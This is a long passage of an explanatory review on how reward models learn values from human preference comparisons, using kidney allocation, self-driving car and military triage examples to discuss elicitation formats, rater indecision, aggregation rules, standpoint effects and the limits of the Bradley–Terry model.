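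The format in which cases are presented therefore partly determines the values a reward model learns. Two developers could show similar people the same yellow-light scenario, one in writing and one on video, and train cars that differ in whether they stop. Neither format is obviously neutral. Video is closer to what a witness would see, while text makes it easier to say exactly what happened and why.

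### Rules of thumb

Even when answers are stable, a reward model can misrepresent the reasoning behind them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Few seemed to add up weighted features, which many models of such choices assume people do. Some dropped most of the features to make the decision manageable. Others gave each patient points for every favourable attribute. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules, four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some of their judgements.

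A weighted sum can predict the wrong choice when a rater's values have a threshold. Suppose a rater cares whether a patient has any dependents, but not how many, and treats having some as worth 10 extra years of life. The best straight-line fit for patients with zero to three dependents makes each dependent worth 3 years. Given a choice between a patient with one dependent who would gain 12 years and a patient with three dependents who would gain 10, the rater chooses the first, because both have dependents and the first gains more. The weighted sum is 15 for the first and 19 for the second, so it ranks the second higher.

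A neural network could learn the threshold, but people inspecting the network would struggle to find the rule. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model with two stages that people can read. The first stage simplifies each feature, for instance by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and can do so differently depending on the patient's other features. The second stage combines the results, either by counting the features that favour each patient or with a Bradley–Terry formula. The algorithm learns each person's simplifications from their choices.

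The team also required that swapping the order of the two options not change which one wins. This isn't guaranteed, since DriveCritic's choices between driving plans sometimes changed with the order. On kidney decisions, the two-stage models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models. This doesn't prove that people think in these two stages, since different procedures can lead to the same choices. But a hospital can check these models by having a doctor judge whether a learned threshold is sensible, which is much harder to do with a million network weights.

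### Priorities that no single choice can show

The two-stage model still scores one pair of patients at a time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) prove that some values can disappear entirely when people judge cases this way. They describe a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks whole policies. They call a priority inseparable if the right choice under it in one case depends on what happens in other cases. "Don't let one region go without" is inseparable, because who should get one kidney depends on who gets the others. "Save as many years of life as possible" is separable, because it favors the same patient whatever happens in other cases.

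In a small example adapted from one of theirs, kidneys of type 1 and type 2 arrive equally often, and each could go to a patient in the north or the south. Northern patients gain slightly more years of life. A rater gives fairness between regions a weight of 90% and years of life 10%. The fairness score is twice the share of kidneys going to the region that gets fewer, and the life-years score is the share going north.

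| Type 1 goes | Type 2 goes | Fairness | Life-years | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the rater is now asked who should get a type 1 kidney, without being told where type 2 kidneys go. Fairness favours by 0.9 whichever region doesn't get the type 2 kidneys. If the rater gives equal weight to their going north or south, the fairness effects cancel. The life-years priority favours the north by 0.05 either way, so the rater leans north. The same happens when the rater is asked about type 2 kidneys.

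A reward model that always prefers the north fits these labels perfectly and would do well on held-out labels too. The policy it recommends sends every kidney north and scores 0.10 with the rater who supplied the labels, although another policy would score 0.95. More labels wouldn't help. A rater who cared only about life-years would also favour the north, and more strongly, but the learner can't tell a weak preference from a noisy rater. Flanigan and Si prove that when an inseparable priority cancels out exactly like this, pairwise choices can't reveal its weight, however the learner models noise.

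A priority that only partly cancels can be misread instead. Suppose a rater wants 60% of kidneys to go north and 40% south, and penalises a policy by the sum of the squared distances between each region's share and its target. An even split then scores −0.02, sending every kidney north scores −0.32, and sending every kidney south scores −0.72. Sending type 1 kidneys north rather than south gains 0.70 if type 2 goes south and loses 0.30 if type 2 goes north, so north scores better on average. The same is true for type 2, so the learner concludes that every kidney should go north.

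The proof assumes that raters treat all possible outcomes of the other cases alike, but real people may not. Someone who believes that the north already gets most of the kidneys might choose the south every time, and the labels would then reflect that belief as well as the wish for fairness. A designer could exploit this by stating in each question how many kidneys each region has received so far. Raters could then express a concern for regional balance, though only for the imbalances the designer thought to mention.

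Driving could have the same problem, although Flanigan and Si don't test this. In any one clip, it may seem reasonable for a car to pass a little closer to a cyclist to stay further from a lorry. A rater who approved of each such pass might still object to a policy that shifts risk onto cyclists millions of times a year, but raters who judge one clip at a time are never asked about that policy.

### Torn, indifferent or sure

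Another problem is that people may have to choose in a survey when they have no clear answer. One of the kidney interviewees said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interview transcripts.

In their model, a person adds up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if there is little evidence on either side, and in conflict if there is a lot on both sides and it nearly balances. The usual reward model keeps only the difference between the two amounts. The amounts of evidence in the table are invented, but the thresholds and noise level come from one of their simulations. A person is indifferent if the total evidence is less than 0.25. Otherwise, they are in conflict if the difference is less than a quarter of the total.

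| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | State of mind | Predicted share choosing A if forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.01 | Indifferent | 62% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | In conflict | 62% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | Sure | 98% |

A forced choice makes the top two rows look the same, even though it hardly matters what the system does in the first, while either option in the second violates something the person cares about deeply. A hospital might be willing to automate the first kind of decision but want a committee to review the second.

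Forcing undecided people to choose can also distort what the learner infers. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates with five features, and varied how those people chose when undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry noise. The resulting policy lost 0.5 to 2.6% of the available value on a typical decision and 17 to 39% in the worst case, where the bias towards similar candidates caused the largest loss. The worst case matters much more for deciding who gets a kidney than for choosing films, where the average loss is the relevant measure.

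They propose letting people say that they can't decide, and learning from that answer. The learner can infer from it that the two sides nearly balance, or that nothing important is at stake. In one simulated setting, the error in the learned weights (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Asking people to distinguish indifference from conflict barely changed the speed of learning.

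Discarding undecided answers produced the largest error, 0.34. This is worrying because discarding them is a natural choice, and both Christiano and colleagues and DriveCritic did much the same.

These simulations assume that people report their state of mind honestly, but real raters might press "can't decide" to save effort. The algorithm also chose the most informative questions it could, which most surveys don't do. When nearly every question left the simulated people undecided, forced choices did better. Still, the button is easy to add, and a developer could check for overuse by bringing back some easy pairs.

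The button does not help with inseparable priorities. For those, Flanigan and Si sketch an approach in which people first state their priorities in words, someone turns the words into formulas, and the learner estimates the weights from the comparisons. A learner given the formula could correctly interpret the answers of the rater who wanted a 60:40 split. When a priority cancels out completely, the questions have to change. Asking that rater to choose between "all kidneys north" and "one type to each region" would immediately reveal the concern for fairness. With thousands of kinds of cases, though, few people could picture two whole policies well enough to compare them.

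### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Some researchers doubt that a machine should learn preferences at all, however good the questions used to elicit them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by a value such as fairness, and that some values may not be measurable on a common scale. They add that the standard theory of rational choice does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

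The kidney studies give this objection some force. Two of them told raters how many crimes each patient had committed. A reward model would learn whatever weight raters gave those crimes, whether or not a hospital should hold a criminal record against someone who needs a kidney. People's preferences can also conflict with the duties of their role. A triage nurse may desperately want to treat a relative first but believe that a nurse must not. That preference is sincere, but it isn't the standard a triage system should learn.

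A defender of preference learning can reply that choices need only be treated as evidence about values, not as the values themselves. Agreed standards need this evidence because their wording doesn't settle how much of one thing to give up for another. Two people may both endorse "fair shares between regions" and then discover from actual cases that one means equal shares while the other would accept a 60:40 split to save more years of life. Looking at cases also reveals flaws in standards that seemed reasonable, like the driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked.

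This reply works well for clear cases, where raters in the kidney studies almost never contradicted themselves. For hard cases, it requires more than current practice provides. If choices are only evidence of values, a rater's considered explanation should sometimes override them, and someone needs a way to mark a label as a slip, a prejudice or a sign of fatigue. The standard training loss doesn't account for such marks, so it gives a tired guess between two patients the same weight as a judgement the rater would defend.

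## Whose judgements count, and how are they combined?

Even raters who never changed their minds would disagree with one another. To train a single reward model, a developer has to combine their answers into one set of scores, usually by pooling all the labels. The loss function already contains a rule for settling disagreements, so the developer doesn't have to choose one.

Suppose the car behind the cyclist in the earlier example can only pass close or wait. Two raters who mostly drive prefer the close pass, and one who mostly cycles strongly prefers waiting. The rewards are invented, and all three answer equally often.

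| | Reward of passing close minus reward of waiting | Share of answers for passing close |
|---|---|---|
| First driver | +2 | 88% |
| Second driver | +2 | 88% |
| Cyclist | −6 | 0.2% |
| One model fitted to all the answers | +0.36 | 59% |

A car that always takes the higher-scoring option will pass close in every such encounter, so it always follows the drivers' preference over the cyclist's. The average of the three raters' individual gaps is −0.67, which favours waiting. Pooling loses the strength of the cyclist's objection because the cyclist already chooses waiting 99.8% of the time, so a stronger objection would barely change the answers.

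This doesn't prove that developers should average the gaps instead. A gap in the Bradley–Terry model measures how consistently someone chooses, and people can be very consistent about things that hardly matter to them. But the pooled score also hides disagreement, since three raters who all leaned slightly towards the close pass would produce the same 59%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) propose a remedy in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was. They prove that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks options as a Borda count would, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Their method instead learns a distribution of possible rewards for each option. For the close pass, that distribution would ideally put two-thirds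 of the weight at +2 and one-third at −6, and waiting would have a reward of 0. A cautious developer could then compare options by their tenth-percentile reward, which would make the car wait.

In a test on language models, some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. Choosing cautiously made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. Whether this would work as well for driving is an open question. Anonymous answers about a single pair can't reveal the range of raters' judgements, so the learner has to infer it from comparisons with many other options. Recording who gave each label would be more direct. Someone also has to pick the percentile, which determines how much influence the strongest objectors have.

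### A vote among 1.3 million models

Another approach is to fit a separate model to each person and combine their predictions by vote. The largest attempt used the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, and the visitor chooses which. Awad and colleagues analysed more than 40 million of these judgements in 2018. People generally wanted cars to spare more lives rather than fewer, people rather than animals, and the young rather than the old, according to the summary in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019).

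Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned part of this survey into a decision procedure. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters and described each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 character types. For each voter, they learned a weight for every feature. Because a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate the options with a million models, they averaged the weights into one model in advance. The car would pick the option that model scores highest. They intended the procedure only for cases where every technical solution has failed and the law does not settle the choice.

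The averaged model picked the right option in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, where a Borda count over rankings sampled from the voters' own models determined which option was right. The figures therefore show that averaging the models loses little, but they don't measure whether the models match what people would choose. Noothigattu and colleagues say they can't know which option the real 1.3 million voters would have picked as a group.

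The individual models may be unreliable, because each voter supplied only about 14 answers for 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features and 30 answers per voter, the learned models led to the correct winner 74.6% of the time. More answers make the models more accurate. In a later project on distributing donated food, many participants answered up to 100 questions, and their models correctly predicted about 90% of comparisons.

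A model that represents the voters accurately could still be unacceptable. Its features include gender and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether those should decide who lives. The 2017 guidelines of Germany's official ethics commission on automated driving had already forbidden any distinction by personal features such as age or gender when an accident is unavoidable.

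### What a minority gets

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often a minority wins under this kind of averaging. They imagine two groups whose members all agree with one another, and draw each group's weights as an arrow. All arrows have the same length, so nobody gains influence by feeling strongly. The angle $\varphi$ between the arrows determines how often the groups disagree. If the minority makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, their geometry implies that it wins this fraction of the disputed cases:

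$$\frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\left(\frac{\alpha \sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}\right)$$

For a minority of one-third, the formula gives these results:

| Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One-third | 32% |
| Half | 30% |
| Two-thirds | 25% |
| Five-sixths | 16% |

The minority gets less than its share of influence even when everyone answers honestly, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. If they disagree about everything, the majority wins every time.

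People can also exaggerate. Drivers who care somewhat about cyclists could answer as if they cared less, to offset what they expect cyclists to report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always make the average match its true view exactly. Whenever such a contest reaches a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. This assumes that people report their weights directly and know roughly what others will report, which is far-fetched for a million anonymous website visitors but much less so for a few dozen representatives setting a hospital's allocation policy.

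Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one randomly chosen person rewards honesty and gives each group influence in proportion to its size, but it leaves a life-and-death policy to chance.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, respond with voting rules that share decisions among voters over time. One of them, Sequential Phragmén, gives every voter imaginary money at the same steady rate, and each decision costs one unit. The first option whose supporters can jointly afford it wins, and those supporters spend all they have. In the three-rater example, the two drivers can pay first, so the car passes close and the cyclist's savings carry over. In the second encounter, both sides can pay at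 the same moment. If the drivers win the tie, the cyclist can pay for the third decision immediately, so the car waits in one encounter out of three.

They tested such rules on Moral Machine data by training a model for each of 197 countries and having the models vote on 100 sets of options chosen to be divisive. They also trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country. That model chose the option with the most votes in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly between countries. Balancing a reward model's training data may therefore not make it fair, since the model trained on balanced data here still mostly chose the option favoured by the largest bloc.

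Sharing out decisions makes sense when a university department hires someone every year, one of the examples Chandak and colleagues give. It is harder to defend on a road. The third cyclist gets more room than the first two only because of an account balance, and nobody on the road can predict how they will be treated. A kidney programme could likewise give different answers to patients with identical needs, depending on whose turn it was.

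A veto may suit safety better, since a cyclist objects to being passed close at all. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for deciding which options are acceptable, leaving the final choice among them for later. Under one rule, a third of the voters can block an option if none of them approves of it and they all rank more than two-thirds of the options above it. If the car had four options and the cyclist ranked the close pass last, the cyclist could block it.

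They compared this with accepting whatever a majority approves. By their measure, the majority rule accepted at least one option that a minority should have been able to block in 37 of 60 kidney cases, but in none of the 60 Moral Machine cases. Majority approval is therefore not always unfair to minorities, so a developer would have to check each domain. Some rules of this kind can also reject every option, which is a problem for a moving car because it has to take some action.

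### Passenger, pedestrian or customer

People's answers can depend on where they imagine themselves in a situation, so a rater may not have one fixed view. Kallioinen and colleagues used virtual reality to show 184 people a car that had to endanger one group or another. Participants watched as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. When the car had to hit two pedestrians or veer towards a cliff edge, the odds of accepting the cliff were 5.3 times as high for observers as for passengers, and 3.6 times as high for pedestrians as for passengers.

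The effect of standpoint appeared only when the choice was clearly between the lives of people inside the car and those outside it. Standpoint made no detectable difference to choices between children and adults, or between people on the pavement and people on the road. Pedestrians also showed no general tendency to protect themselves at other pedestrians' expense. When the alternative to hitting pedestrians was a parked van rather than a cliff, almost everyone chose the van.

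In a second experiment, 368 people watched simple animations online. In some, a human driver could swerve into a freight train to save pedestrians. People who watched from a pedestrian's perspective tended to favour swerving even when only one pedestrian was at risk, while observers became clearly more willing to accept it only when four were. For self-driving cars, the three standpoints mostly agreed, and acceptance rose once two pedestrians were in danger. This is reassuring for developers, although a few minutes in a pedestrian's position is a weak substitute for walking to school along a fast road every day. The human labels in the driving datasets came mostly from trained raters and one researcher, not from anyone in the scenes.

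The same person can also give different answers as a citizen and as a customer. In a 2016 study that Kallioinen and colleagues describe, Bonnefon and colleagues found that people thought it more moral for a car to endanger fewer lives, even if that put its occupants at risk, but preferred to buy a car that would protect its occupants. A carmaker could fit a reward model to either set of answers and truthfully say that the model had learned from human preferences. The moral answers have the better claim to govern the car, because the buying preferences leave out everyone outside the car. However, an impartial car can protect people only if someone buys it.

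### Matching the system to one medic

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has a programme called In the Moment that adjusts a system to match one decision-maker instead of combining people's views. DARPA (2022) explained that two experienced military leaders facing the same situation may choose differently, and that there is often no single right answer. The programme's main test case has been battlefield triage, or deciding whom to treat first.

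*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes four attributes that the evaluation team measured in each medic. Merit focus is how much a medic ranks patients by the patients' moral responsibility for what happened. Affiliation focus is how much a medic favours patients close to their own unit. The other two are how much weight medics give to their own safety, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have.

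A medic's answers to test scenarios set a target on each attribute. In the system built by the contractor Kitware, a language model rates how strongly each available option reflects the attributes, and simple arithmetic selects the option closest to the target. As an invented example, suppose that treating the victim first rates 0.9 out of 1 on merit focus and treating the attacker first rates 0.1. The system would treat the victim first for a medic who scores 0.8 on merit focus, and the attacker first for a medic who scores 0.2. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on a similar system, shows the same switch. When its prompt asked for high "moral desert", the system chose to treat a person who had tried to stop a thief first, and the thief afterwards.

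The alignment score measures how closely a system's decisions match the choices a person made in the test scenarios. The programme tests whether a higher score makes people more willing to hand decisions over to the system. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) uses "trust" to mean this willingness. Participants see decisions from a system matched to them, a mismatched one and an unadjusted baseline. They rate their trust in each and choose which they would delegate to.

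McVay and colleagues report results for 64 military medical personnel. Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the systems were matched on one attribute and at 0.23 when they were matched on several. It therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. When participants had to choose between two systems, those who delegated picked the matched one over the baseline 85% of the time. These results are compatible because some people rate every system highly and others rate none highly, which weakens the correlation but matters less in a direct choice. The forced choice doesn't show how many medics would rather have kept the decision themselves.

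These measurements don't come from a fully independent team. CACI, the company that leads the evaluation, is a DARPA contractor, and the slides were co-written by staff of Kitware and of RTX BBN, which helped develop the attribute measures. The slides also state that the attribute scores predicted how medics behaved in a virtual mass-casualty scene, but don't give the size of the effect. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that its system earned higher trust ratings in the first phase, but gives no figures. It describes 85% as a goal for the second phase, up from 60%.

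Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes the method but reports no measured results. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Concealing this kept prejudice for or against machines from affecting the answers. However, the trial therefore tested willingness to delegate to a like-minded colleague, and participants who knew the "medic" was an AI might have answered differently.

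### Does trust show that the decisions are right?

Willingness to delegate is worth measuring because a system can't help patients if medics refuse to use it, but it is much weaker evidence that the system's decisions are good. If two medics have opposite views on treating attackers, each will tend to trust a system that shares their view, so their trust can't show which of them is right. Shortland, Cohn and colleagues found that 263 civilians with no medical training also trusted a triage AI more when it agreed with their own choices, though agreement with untrained people is hardly evidence of medical quality.

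Broader research on trust is consistent with this. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they believed an AI was accurate, which may differ from its actual accuracy. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations?* (2021) cites an experiment in which people followed a robot's instructions in a high-risk situation even after watching it make mistakes.

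DARPA's best defence is that In the Moment is for choices on which competent people reasonably differ. When two options are both acceptable, it makes sense to follow the medic who will answer for the outcome. But something other than trust has to establish that both are acceptable. Affiliation focus is a hard case because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. A system that reproduces a medic's preference for patients from the same unit could earn that medic's trust and still break this rule. The alignment score also doesn't include the patients' own views.

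### Lay people, experts and those at risk

The public should have a say because nearly everyone uses roads and may someday need a kidney transplant. But Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors to the Moral Machine may know little about the dilemmas and spend little time on them. They expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out, but that applies only to random errors, not to mistakes that most visitors share.

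Popular judgement also conflicts with expert guidance. In the virtual reality study, about 84% of choices favoured endangering one person on the pavement over two on the road, but the German commission says that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against basing law or ethical rules on simplified dilemmas, and don't treat the popular answer as a correction to the guideline.

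Experts can better predict what will happen. An engineer can estimate how often a close pass ends in a collision, and a transplant surgeon can estimate how long a patient will live. But these estimates don't determine how much risk a cyclist should bear to save a driver ten seconds. In the Moment exists because even experienced decision-makers disagree about such trade-offs.

People at risk know things about the harm that others overlook, and they have to live with the result. The food project drew its voters from donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the charity's staff, and Noothigattu and colleagues describe the voters' answers as exceptionally thoughtful. Those affected can also favour themselves, as the passengers did at the cliff edge, and they rarely all want the same thing. A panel drawn from a kidney waiting list would leave out patients who never got onto it.

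For driving, it is probably most defensible to ask each group about what it knows or has at stake. Engineers would estimate the danger of passing a cyclist closely, cyclists would say how much danger they find intolerable, and a public authority would decide how much delay is acceptable to avoid it. An ordinary preference label combines all three judgements. When a rater marks the close pass as better, the reward model gets no information about whether the rater thought it was safe or thought the cyclist should accept the risk.

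## What does a rater's choice tell the learning system?

A preference label records which option the rater chose, but not the basis for the choice. To infer rewards from labels, a learning system therefore needs an assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the system can learn the wrong reward even when raters are honest and careful.

Most systems assume that raters add up the reward within each clip and tend to pick the clip with the larger total, or partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead judge how far a clip departs from the best decisions available, which they call its regret:

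$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected total reward from situation $s_t$ onwards, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the highest expected total reward after taking action $a_t$ there. Either quantity then goes into the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model, with lower regret counting as better. A clip in which every decision is the best available has zero regret, whatever the outcome.

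### A lucky overtake and an unlucky wait

Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist just before a blind bend, and we give each outcome an invented penalty. Overtaking has no penalty if the road beyond is clear, but 1% of the time a lorry is coming, and the crash has a penalty of 1,000. Waiting has a penalty of 1 for the delay, and 1% of the time the driver behind bumps into the car, which adds another 20. The average penalty is 10 for overtaking and 1.2 for waiting. A rater compares a clip in which the car overtakes without crashing with one in which it waits and gets bumped.

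| Clip | Partial return | Average result of the decision | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes, road is clear | 0 | −10 | 8.8 |
| Waits, gets bumped | −21 | −1.2 | 0 |

Raters who compare partial returns will almost always choose the overtake, while raters who compare regret will almost always choose the wait. If raters judge decisions but the learner models them as judging outcomes, it can fit their choice of the wait only by assigning a higher reward to a bump from behind than to a clean overtake.

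The opposite mistake, treating judgements of outcomes as judgements of decisions, is more dangerous. Most pairs of clips will show an uneventful overtake and an uneventful wait, so raters who judge outcomes will choose the overtake about 73% of the time. A system that treats their choices as judgements of decisions will learn that cars should overtake on blind bends. Waymo's raters have hindsight, which may lead them to judge outcomes.

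Partial return also ignores what happens after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another escaping with a scrape. If the speeding car's clip stops just before the impact, it contains no penalty, so its partial return is higher. Its regret is also higher, because a crash is now unavoidable.

To see which model describes people better, the team taught online participants a delivery game. A van gains 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually loses a small amount for each move. Across 1,812 labels from 50 people, the average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond roughly to giving the rater's actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model does better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

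Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal play more often than those learned with the partial return model when labels were scarce. With plenty of labels, both models nearly always led to near-optimal play. However, the partial return model needed a second batch of labels that the team collected only to improve its results, and without that batch it did worse than moving at random.

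Each move in this game always had the same result, so the study shows that raters care where the van is at the end of a clip, but it doesn't show how they account for luck. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best decision, which is hard when they are judging an emergency manoeuvre or a case of a rare disease.

### Fitting the raters to the model

Developers can also try to make raters choose the way the algorithm assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. They showed raters each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate it, or changed only the question. The new questions asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making", instead of which path raters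 preferred.

| Change | Raters, with and without the change | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 or 43, and 42 | Clear | Clear |
| Training in the same game | 10 and 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 and 10 | Clear | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 and 9 | Small | Not significant |

Showing raters the quantity is only a proof of concept, because the developer would already have to know the reward. Training people in one game and testing them in another is closer to real use. Regret training had no effect in that test, possibly because people found the calculation tiring. Still, untrained raters' choices fitted the regret model better than trained raters' choices fitted the partial return model.

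The team also tried a version where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. They tested two reworded questions with ten raters per group, and neither moved people significantly towards its intended model. One was meant to focus raters on the reward in the clip and where the van ended up, but it moved them towards the regret model instead. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect.

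Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their values, not the values themselves. That claim is easier to defend in a game with a published scoring system than on a road, where training could easily teach raters what to value. They also suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions. In a lottery, judgements of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A driving rater could likewise say which clip ended better and, separately, which car made the better decision.

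Labels that fit the assumed model better don't always produce a better reward. Raters trained to use partial return followed it closely, yet the rewards learned from their labels led to worse play than those learned from untrained raters' labels. The team attributes this to a weakness of partial return. Adding the same amount to every second's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy if trips vary in length.

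Suppose a car is 100 seconds from its destination, and the reward is −1 for each second of driving and −50 for a crash, which ends the trip. Crashing immediately then gives a higher total reward than arriving. If the reward for every second is one point higher, driving scores zero and arriving is better. Labels on equal-length clips fit both rewards equally well. Researchers often avoid the problem by making every simulator run the same length, but real trips vary in length.

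### When everyone agrees

The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a preference from how much raters disagree, so it has little information about that size when they all agree, as they should about the most serious harms. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two corrections to a chatbot's answer, one that fixes an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

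Suppose that 73% of raters prefer no delay to a delay, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and that 1,000 out of 1,000 prefer a delay to a collision. Because the second choice is unanimous, its reward gap has no finite estimate without regularisation, such as a penalty on large network weights. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a finite fit exists only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group contains an option that was preferred at least once to an option in the other.

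A developer can get a finite answer by adding one imaginary vote for the collision. The gap is then $\ln(1000/1)$, or about 6.9. With no delay scored at 0, a delay scores −1 and a collision −7.9. A planner that maximises average reward will accept a collision risk $p$ to avoid the delay as long as

$$p \times 7.9 < 1$$

so it will accept a risk of up to about 13%. No rater endorsed this trade. More raters barely help:

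| Raters, all preferring a delay to a collision | Fitted gap | Collision risk accepted to avoid a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7% |

For the planner to refuse any risk above one in a million, the number of unanimous raters would have to be more than 400,000 digits long. A different form of regularisation would give different figures, but they would still depend on a technical setting rather than on how bad raters think a collision is.

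A developer could add intermediate cases that divide raters, such as hard braking, a scraped mirror and a broken wrist. Each contested pair would have a finite reward gap, and the gaps would add up. But each gap would still measure how consistently raters choose rather than how bad the harm is.

Raters' mistakes are informative if they follow the assumed pattern. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the sizes of rewards, while error-free comparisons may reveal only their order. They warn that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the sizes.

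Knowing only which option a rater prefers, and not by how much, can lead to a large loss. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies language models that can't tell all their queries apart and so must use the same strategy for many of them. It proves that for any such model and learning method, there is a goal for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons lead to a result far below the best achievable. The shortfall can grow with the number of strategies. This is a worst case, but it resembles a familiar danger in driving. If all comparisons count equally, a policy that wins 99 by saving a second and loses one by killing a cyclist is rated as excellent.

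### Asking about gambles

One remedy is to ask raters to choose between risks. Suppose they split evenly between a certain delay and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a collision with no delay otherwise. If they weigh outcomes by their probability, they consider a collision 100,000 times as bad as the delay. A planner with that reward would choose the delay over any larger risk of collision. The question is useful because raters split evenly, which they would never do if the collision were certain.

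This idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that a person's consistent choices between gambles determine how much that person values each outcome, on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for trajectories.

People are much less consistent about gambles than the theory requires. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people repeat the same risky choice only about 75 to 85% of the time. Its method, tested on a simulated investor, estimates a person's values and the size of their errors, assuming that the person prefers more to less and dislikes risk. Collisions pose a harder problem because the relevant risks are tiny. If a rater reacts the same way to a 1 in 10,000 risk as to a 1 in 100,000 risk,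 the inferred badness of a collision can be wrong by a factor of ten.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected over 25,000 judgements. Labelling took roughly 6 to 10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on choices, though this test favoured the model trained on amounts. The method distinguishes trivial improvements from important ones, but the payments were hypothetical. The amounts also reflect only what the person asked would pay, so a driver's answer about avoiding hurting a cyclist would leave out what the cyclist would pay.

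### Different rewards behind the same labels

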